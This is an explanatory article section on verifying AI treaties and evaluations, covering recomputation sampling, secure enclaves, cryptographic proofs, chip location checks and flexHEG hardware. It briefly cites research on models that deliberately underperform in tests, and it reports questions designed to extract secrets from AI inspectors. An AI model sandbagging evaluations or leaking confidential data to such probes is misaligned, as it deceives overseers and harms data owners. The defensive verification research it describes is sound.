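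The tools also have to match the rule. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims an operator might need to prove, such as that its chips run only a model that has passed certain tests, or that training uses agreed code and data. Amodo develops tools for such checks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It points out that some tools can support several rules while others serve only one, and that engineers first need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most.

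### Running the work again

Recomputation tests a declaration by repeating part of the work. The operator divides each job into segments and records the code, data and state of the model at the start and end of each one. It then gives the verifier a commitment to these records, so it cannot change them later. The verifier chooses some segments at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them and compares the results with the records.

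Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments have false declarations. A random segment is honest with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* random segments are all honest with probability (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. The chance of catching at least one false declaration is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

For example, 10,000 H100s running for a month at half their peak speed perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 4% of that, so if the operator declared it as something else, *f* would be 0.04. Checking 17 segments would give the verifier a 50% chance of finding a false one, just enough for deterrence in the first section's payoff table. Checking 75 would raise it to 95%. If the month's work consists of 100,000 segments, the verifier would have to repeat less than a thousandth of it.

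Checking a larger data centre takes more samples. With 100,000 chips, the same run would be only 0.4% of the work, and a 95% chance of catching it would require checking about 750 segments. The verifier's share of the computing would stay the same, because the total work would also be ten times as large.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample and that a repeated segment always reveals a false declaration. If it reveals only half of them, *f* is effectively 0.02, and a sample of 75 segments has a 78% chance of exposing the cheat. Chips can also produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the comparison has to allow some difference. If the check still rejects one honest segment in a thousand, a sample of 75 will wrongly accuse an honest operator about 7% of the time. A wider tolerance would reduce these errors but make false declarations harder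 to spot. Baker and colleagues say more work is needed on controlling this variation and on testing for code and data designed to mislead a partial re-run.

Recomputation covers only work that the operator has declared, so the verifier must also check that the declarations account for all the chips' time. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the total from physical measurements such as power use. In the example above, a 4% error in the estimate would be as large as the entire prohibited run. Their list of problems also includes estimating how efficiently a cluster should perform a given job and how much power it should use. A small gap in the total is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of work might have filled it, which is a reason to combine accounting with sensors that recognise training.

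Re-running the segments also lets the verifier check whether a run stayed within the limit. The declared code determines how many operations each segment requires, and adding these up gives the total for the run. MIRI's draft would count further training of an existing model separately and cap it at 10²³ FLOP, because dozens of models had already exceeded the main limit by mid-2025.

The trusted computer would hold some of the operator's most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which states install specialised verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to run the tests without revealing the data. This second facility could use secure enclaves (protected areas of a chip) or cryptographic proofs, and either would have to withstand attack by a state.

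### How ready the tools are

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined their request and found that no AI verification technology was mature. It reported that "barely 50 people" worldwide work on technical verification and called even that count optimistic.

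Workshop attendance suggests a field of similar size. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that the Future of Life Institute initiated a meeting on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, but it covered trustworthy evidence about AI systems in general. Many attendees may not work on checking data centres, so IFP's estimate may still be right.

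The cost of equipment also limits this research. IFP estimated that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a cluster suitable for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. It found that most promising methods had not yet reached the stage of a working prototype. It proposed shared test facilities and a competition in which teams would run real AI workloads on clusters of less than one megawatt, make mock agreements, and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching other teams doing so. The next step would be a pilot data centre with verification built in. These projects would show what experiments on single chips cannot, including how many false alarms a whole cluster produces and how much the checks cost.

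IFP's proposals also concern a wider problem than the test case. A limit on training does not stop a company from using existing models to do AI research, which is part of what worried the employees. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing models were probably too weak for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved.

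MIRI's draft agreement would require each country, within 120 days, to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility and submit a register of its chips. Inspectors could use cameras, sensors, declarations and recomputation to check how the chips were used. If the agreement's technical body decided that these methods could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually verify that they stayed off.

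Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown a reliable last resort, because the operator of a central facility can cut power to all its chips at once. But it would also stop chips that answer permitted requests along with those suspected of training, and a state that relied on the permitted chips would have a strong reason to leave the agreement. IFP warned that, without better verification tools, pacing AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it". Scher and colleagues would accept a pause, since they want to halt progress towards superintelligence anyway. Governments that want to keep most uses of AI running would need working verification tools before they could sign such a deal.

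## Proving a claim without revealing the data

Recomputation requires an operator to hand its code, data and model to a computer that both sides trust. The same problem arises in a smaller task, when an outside body wants to test a company's AI model with secret questions and the company wants to keep the model's weights secret. If the company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data and inflate the model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models examined. If the tester receives the weights instead, somebody might steal the tester's copy of the company's main asset.

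*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) described the general form of this problem. Dafoe was a co-author, as were several members of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a rule, set beforehand, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

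Such rules are hard to enforce because whoever receives information can copy it, so a tester can't take back a question after sending it. Information also comes bundled together, so a company might have to reveal its whole model to let outsiders check one score. A trusted go-between could hold both the model and the test questions and release only the score, but then somebody has to watch the go-between. Trask and Bluemke's group divided enforcing a rule into five parts, which apply to the secret test as follows.

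| Part | What it requires in the secret test |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The tester cannot read the weights, and the company cannot read the questions |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to a weight or a question |
| Input verification | The weights belong to the model the company says it submitted, and the questions come from the tester |
| Output verification | The result comes from running that model on those questions |
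| Flow governance | Neither side can change the arrangement alone |

Engineers have four main methods for meeting these requirements, and none of them covers all five parts by itself.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A test inside one would go through these steps:

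1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. The company or the tester rents a machine with such a chip and starts an enclave. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a fresh key, which it destroys afterwards. The party that rents the machine can switch the enclave off but can't look inside.
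3. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the result. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The company and the tester each compare the fingerprints with those of software they have inspected. Each also supplies a random number, which the attestation must include to show that it is new.
5. If everything matches, the company sends its weights and the tester sends its questions over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

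The fingerprints identify the software only if people can rebuild it from public source code and get the same values. Otherwise, people know only that some fixed program is running. If the company wants to hide parts of its code, the parties can agree on a list of harmless functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, and software can check that the hidden parts call nothing else. The tester then knows that the hidden code can't send the test questions anywhere.

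Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, including trusting it not to collude with the cloud provider that owns the machine. The protection can also fail if someone finds a flaw in the protected software or a side channel, a physical clue such as timing or power use that reveals secret data. The enclave's output can also reveal information, since a tester who receives the model's full answers learns more about the model than one who receives only a score.

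Enclaves slow a model only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion weights inside protected processors. On ordinary processors (CPUs), the protection reduced output per second by less than 10% and increased delays by less than 20%. On Nvidia's H100 GPUs, it reduced output by 4% to 8%, and by less when the chips handled more or longer inputs. Running a model without a GPU slows it much more. In *SpliTEE* (2026), a CPU was measured to be 13 times slower than a GPU, and a CPU enclave 14 times slower.

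### Three trials with enclaves

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the public model GPT-2 stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people's decisions took the rest, about 96%. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had not protected either organisation's real secrets.

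In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that also covers use of the model after the test. One enclave compresses the model if necessary and attests that the small version came from the large one. A second enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation that links the model, the questions and the score. When a customer later uses the model, a third enclave attests that the reply came from the model that received that score.

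Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of that factor came from using a CPU, since the same CPU without an enclave cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model. The attestation can show that the compressed model was made from the full one, but its score may not hold for the full model.

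A trial with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, taken from a reserve that the benchmark body MLCommons had never shown to any model. Only AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers to these prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content. The technical report gives no scores, so the trial is evidence that two organisations can carry out the procedure, but not evidence of how safe the model is.

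The testers still relied heavily on Google. Enclaves are meant to protect users from the cloud provider, but here that provider, Google, also owned the model under test. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Some of the model's code was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, although its source code is open.

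The hardware was another weak point. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, wrote that the H100 chip used in this trial, unlike protected CPUs, could not keep data in its own memory confidential, so operators had to isolate it by other means. The model was also small enough to run on a single H100, whereas the largest models need many connected chips, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work. They now regard legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing, as the 2024 trial had suggested.

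### Computing on hidden numbers

Secure multi-party computation relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The company splits each weight *w* into two random-looking shares that add up to *w*, and gives one to each of two servers. The tester does the same with each number *x* in its questions. Neither server can work out *w* or *x* from its own shares. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its shares of them.

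Multiplication is harder. Before the test, the servers receive shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *ab*. They then reveal to each other *d* = *w* − *a* and *e* = *x* − *b*, which disclose nothing because *a* and *b* are random and secret. The product follows from

*wx* = (*a* + *d*)(*b* + *e*) = *ab* + *db* + *ea* + *de*.

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, and one of them also adds *de*. If *w* is 6, *x* is 5, *a* is 2 and *b* is 9, then *d* is 4 and *e* is −4, and the sum is 18 + 36 − 8 − 16 = 30. At the end, each server has a share of the model's answer and sends it to the tester, who adds the two shares.

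In the secret test, the company and the tester could each run one server, and neither would have a reason to reveal its own secret. However, efficient versions such as *FuseFSS* (2026) assume that both servers follow the protocol, and reveal the model's shape, such as the size of its layers. The basic method also doesn't stop the company from supplying the weights of a safer model than the one it sells.

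The servers must also exchange messages throughout the calculation. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, the three-server system PUMA needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Most experiments still use much smaller models. Adding parties increases the delay even when they all run on one machine. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a very small network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four.

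Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The tester encrypts its questions and sends them to the company, which runs the model on the encrypted numbers. The answers come out encrypted, and only the tester has the key. The company can combine the encrypted inputs with its own weights because the encryption preserves arithmetic. For example, tripling an encrypted 5 gives an encrypted 15, and adding two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum.

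Each operation adds random noise, however, and too much noise makes the answer unreadable, so the company must periodically refresh the encrypted numbers, a step called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping took 62.3% of the running time in an earlier system, NEXUS. *ENSI* (2025) cut that share to 1% and was more than twice as fast, using a model with 700 million weights. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite another system as taking about ten minutes to process one short text with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights.

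The tester only has to trust the mathematics to keep its questions private. But the company controls the whole computation, and the tester can't tell which model produced the answers.

### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof can fill that gap. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, as an operator does for its records in recomputation. For each question, it runs the model and writes the calculation as a long list of equations. It then produces a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy all the equations and lead to the stated answer. The tester checks the proof without learning the weights, and has to trust the cryptography but not a chipmaker.

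*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) combined such proofs to certify a model's benchmark score. The system worked on models ranging from tiny networks to medium-sized transformers, the type of network behind language models. To save computing, the company could produce a proof only if a user challenged an answer.

This method hides the company's weights from the tester, but it can't hide the test questions from the company, which needs them to run the model and write the proof. The tester could wait to reveal the questions until the company has committed to its weights. The company could then no longer train that model on them, but the tester would need new questions for the next test.

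Proofs take much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an established system, on Llama-2-7B. Producing a proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. *ZKTorch* (2025), a more general system, took about 2,646 seconds per token for the same model on a server with 4 terabytes of memory, according to *DiFR* (2025).

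The table uses these figures to estimate how long one system would take to handle 1,000 multiple-choice questions one after another, with a one-token answer to each.

| Method | Model | Measured cost | Time for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an H100 | Llama 2 | 4–8% less output per second | Up to 9% longer than without an enclave |
| Multi-party computation (PUMA) | 7 billion weights | 5 minutes per token | 3.5 days |
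| Homomorphic encryption | 110 million weights | 10 minutes per text | 7 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds per proof | 4.5 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof (ZKTorch) | 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds per token | 31 days |

A few days may be acceptable for an important test. But if the model had to write 100 tokens per answer, multi-party computation would take almost a year. The models in the table are also far smaller than the leading ones, which helps explain why the trials with AI companies used enclaves.

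Researchers are trying to reduce the computing resources that proofs require. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once, and checking a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework designed for the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3, with proofs that stay the same size however large the model is. The lightweight scheme tested against zkLLM commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the model's weights.

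### An AI inspector

These methods suit tests that a computer can run as a fixed calculation. Other questions need judgement, such as whether a company's training data contained paraphrases of the tester's questions. Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed giving such questions to an AI model that acts as an inspector. The parties agree on the model, its exact instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model examines the confidential data and answers the question, and the system then erases everything the model was given.

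In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' private data unsafely. An AI inspector reads the business's code and database, and can output only "YES" or "NO". A human inspector would leave knowing much more, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but twenty answers could distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so the parties would also have to limit the number of questions.

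The guarantees depend on the inspector's reliability. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol computes a defined function, but nobody can prove that a model understands an instruction in ordinary language as both sides meant it. Shumailov and colleagues therefore call the guarantees heuristic. Publishing the inspector's weights would let each side examine it, but would also let a company search in private for inputs that fool it. If the weights stay secret, the parties can't fully check the inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a mutually trusted AI evaluator as very useful, but dependent on favourable developments in AI.

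In a small test by Shumailov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether the colourings of 1,000 random graphs obeyed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but an ordinary program can check a colouring perfectly, so parties should use a model as the inspector only where judgement is needed.

Duddu and He built a working version in which small language models inside an enclave answered free-text questions about private data. In a reading test, questions designed to extract secrets succeeded every time against two of the three models and 57% of the time against the third. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions, and added another model to screen answers and rewrite any that leaked secrets. Across three applications, the average success rate fell to 5% or less. At 5% per question, an attacker who asked 20 independent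 questions would have a 64% chance of extracting something. Screening added 8.6 seconds to answers that had taken about two or three seconds.

The reported leak rates may also be too low. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to screen the answers and to check whether a hint or paraphrase had revealed a secret. A leak that Qwen3-8B fails to detect could pass the screen and go uncounted. Literal repetition of a secret is easier to rule out, because they measured it by matching text. An inspector that could answer only yes or no would leak less, but it could still give the wrong answer.

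### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof or attestation can show that a particular model took a particular test, but not that the test was a good one. A model with a true failure rate of 0.6% would pass all 500 questions on a test about 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰), yet at a million requests a day it would fail 6,000 times. If the questions are secret, outsiders also can't judge whether they cover the right dangers. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research on models that deliberately underperform in tests, and an attestation would accurately record the misleading score.

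The company might also have other models. The final step of Attestable Audits lets a customer confirm that a reply came from the tested model, but gives no information about models the company uses only internally. An agreement between states would therefore need both private tests of declared models and the accounting for all large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues propose.

### Attestation as a commercial product

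Companies already sell attestation for more ordinary purposes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its instructions. Anthropic has published its own technical approach. Even without a treaty, customers want such services because they worry about confidential data.

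In August 2026, a group of companies announced a common format for such evidence, called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence). According to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, a TRACE record shows which software ran, under which policies, and what kinds of data it handled. The company OPAQUE originated the standard and developed it with AMD, Intel and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, with support from Microsoft. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, now governs it. WAM was reporting an announcement by the Abu Dhabi institute, so this is evidence of who backs the standard, not how many customers use it.

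A shared format would let an auditor read records from different manufacturers' chips without relying on the operator's word. The auditor would still have to trust the manufacturers, because each record's authenticity ultimately depends on their keys. Two companies that buy the same American chips may find that acceptable, but China would have more reason to doubt an attestation that depends on Intel, AMD or Nvidia, and the United States would have similar doubts about Chinese chips. A rival's intelligence service might also attack the machines directly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that would protect models from such attackers with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. Because these facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response.

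## Chips that report or limit their own use

Engineers can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal, using the secret key behind the chip's attestation. They have also proposed a more ambitious design in which a second processor beside the AI chip blocks work that breaks an agreed rule. Location checks are already reaching the market, but chips that enforce rules are still mostly proposals.

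### Locating a chip by its delay

A location check uses a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the signal had at most *t*/2 seconds for each direction. The distance *d* between server and chip, in kilometres, therefore satisfies

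*d* ≤ 300,000 × *t*/2.

Suppose the server is in Singapore, the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and the reply takes 6 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 900 km of Singapore. This bound is three times the true distance, but it is enough to rule out Hainan, the island at China's southern end. Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal would need more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back.

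The bound is loose because light travels through optical fibre at only about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Cables also follow indirect routes, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the bound. If congestion delayed the reply to 14 milliseconds, the server could no longer rule out Hainan. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, never nearer.

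Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles with a dozen or more servers, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives about 50 miles. Both groups support a bill that would encourage such checks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites Tech Times for the figure. Placing a chip within 20 miles would require accounting for all but 0.2 or 0.3 milliseconds of the delay.

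An error of 60 miles hardly matters for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It matters more in Hanoi, which is less than 100 miles from the Chinese border. CSET also pointed out that a location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would still pass the check.

Location checks would be cheap. Brass and Aarne, who studied the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes research finding that fewer than 500 landmarks would cover the whole world accurately.

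Location checks based on the speed of light might fail if a smuggler can move a chip's key. Someone with physical access to a chip in China could extract its key and load it into a device in Malaysia, which would answer on the chip's behalf. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel proposed identifying each chip by physical traits of its hardware rather than by a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

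### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and US authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. Nvidia, which designs many of these chips, introduced a tracking service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Nvidia says customers install a small program on the machines that contain its GPUs, and can then see the GPUs' condition and use at each location. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported Nvidia's assurance that the software had no kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely).

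At first the program was voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company later required it of cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that rent GPUs to others) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia's explanation that customers would use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. Nvidia announced the change the day before its chief executive was due to answer lawmakers' questions about chips allegedly diverted to China.

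Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of chip. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts or which models it covers. Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100.

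The program runs on the customer's own machines, and a smuggler would not install it, so it mostly helps customers who want to comply. It can still help auditors, who would have a list of chips that should be reporting and could ask about any that weren't.

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025, and a House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The original Senate text would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on exported chips.

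Later drafts are more flexible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill that allows one year and several methods. Exporters could satisfy it with signal timing, regular inspections at the customer's site, or signed statements from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. The text exempts chips inside the United States and states that the law does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or location checks that need new hardware. This wording means only that the Act does not order these features, and it leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers in place, so it is weaker than the explicit ban that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes.

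By 11 November 2026, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip sales to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to keep all three in the final bill, and that the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

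*Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues against compulsory tracking, warning that hackers could exploit the new features to attack systems that rely on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that tracking a chip by timing a signal gives nobody hidden access to it. This answer works well for simple timing checks, but less well for any mechanism that lets outsiders send commands to the chip.

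The Act would support an export control, in which one state tracks what it has sold to others. It would tell China nothing about American data centres. Under a mutual agreement, each country would have to make its chips respond to landmarks that the other trusts, and each would still need to know what the other's chips were computing.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a design called flexHEG, which places an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state. The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the chip has done and, if its owners choose, enforce rules.

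Tennenholtz's program games assume a computer that both players trust. A guarantee processor built into each side's chips would be such a computer. Its inventors want it to be open source so that both sides can inspect its logic.

This example of how enforcement might work combines features from several proposals. Suppose the United States and China forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP without a licence that both have signed, and an operator with 10,000 chips starts a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

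1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip performs.
2. The processors exchange signed counts and add them up. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run reaches the limit after about 28 hours. Each chip has then done only 10²⁰ operations, so no single count would reveal the violation.
3. As the total approaches the limit, the processors look for a valid licence.
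4. If there is none, they stop the job. In one proposal that Ansari describes, the chip halts at the limit. In another, it drops to 1% of its normal speed.
5. If the operator opens an enclosure to get around the rule, sensors trigger the erasure of the chip's secret keys. The chip can no longer sign a valid count, so other processors can reject its messages. The enclosure could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

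Adding up the FLOP used by different groups of chips can count shared training twice. Suppose two groups start from the same partly trained model, which has already used 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Each group adds 10²³ FLOP, and the operator then merges the results. The true total is 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is legal. If the processors simply added the two models' FLOP counts, they would get 1.4 × 10²⁴ and stop a permitted run. FlexHEG therefore includes a way to prevent double counting.

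The same hardware could also let the run continue and sign a record of its size for inspectors to read. In the first section's terms, this version would inform the other side, while a version that stops the run would bind the chip's owner.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and make them. This could matter to rivals who don't trust each other's factories. The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock, because an operator who could set it back could keep using an expired licence.

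Other designs put the controls inside the AI chip. Petrie has proposed thousands of small security blocks, each of which controls a piece of essential circuitry and has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. At zero, the block shuts off its circuitry until it receives a new signed licence. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no enclosure would protect them. A cheaper option would use the counters that already track the H100's operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against someone determined to cheat.

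### How close the designs are to working

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the published research on twenty ways to govern AI through hardware and rated how ready each one was in April 2026. He rated a mechanism "currently deployable" if working versions existed, "near-term" if it needed engineering but no basic research, "require R&D" if it was plausible but had no working prototype, and "speculative" if there was no clear way to build it. The table shows some of his ratings.

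| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Locating chips by signal delay, using software | Near-term |
| Keeping a register of chips | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proving how a model was trained | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG's signed claims | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D |
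| Limits on connections between chips, built into the chips | Speculative |
| Several parties jointly authorising a training run | Speculative |

Ansari concluded that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. His ratings summarise other researchers' published work, not anything he built or tested himself, and where those researchers disagreed he took the more cautious view.

Some components already exist. The H100 can attest to its software, and Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying. But neither has to withstand a government that owns the machine and has years to take it apart. Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules, and they think strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Nobody has published a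 measurement of how much an AI chip would slow down if all its data passed through a second processor.

Chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. Ansari recommends a tamper-evident design, which reveals interference even if it can't prevent it, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use. Under the payoffs in the first section's table, that can be enough to deter cheating. But someone has to notice the tampering in time to respond, so these chips would still need inspections.

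On-chip controls would also take years to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. If work had started when he published his study, the controls would have been widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. They depend on a small number of companies making all the advanced chips, and he expects that concentration to weaken over a similar period.

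### Who holds the update keys

The rules in an agreement would need to change over time, for example to lower a computing limit as algorithms improve. A flexHEG chip could accept new rules as a software update if the update carried the right digital signatures, so whoever held the signing keys would control the chip.

If one government held the only key, it could rewrite the rules for everyone. Petrie and his co-authors suggest that licences might instead need the approval of all, or a majority, of a group of governments. If *k* of *n* key holders must sign, any *k* can act together and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block the rest. With five governments and a threshold of three, any three could impose a rule on the other two. A threshold of four protects minorities better but lets any two governments block a change. With only two governments, either can act alone if one signature is enough, and either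 can block a change if both are needed.

The effect of a government's refusal to sign depends on what happens without its signature. If the existing rules stay in force, refusing only preserves the status quo, but it can also stop the others from tightening a limit that has become too loose. If the chips stop working unless both sides keep renewing their licences, either side can switch them off by refusing. This makes cheating less useful, since the other side can respond immediately, but it also lets each government threaten the other with a shutdown.

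Nobody has built a system of this kind for training runs. According to Ansari, designers still have to decide how to manage the keys, who should hold them, and what happens if a key holder doesn't respond. The test-ban experts of 1958 left a similar question about inspections unsettled. The parties have to agree on a voting rule before cryptography can enforce it.

### The surveillance objection

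In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published "Plan A", a proposal for a deal between the United States and China on advanced AI. Critics of its chip rules said the plan would create an Orwellian dystopia or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

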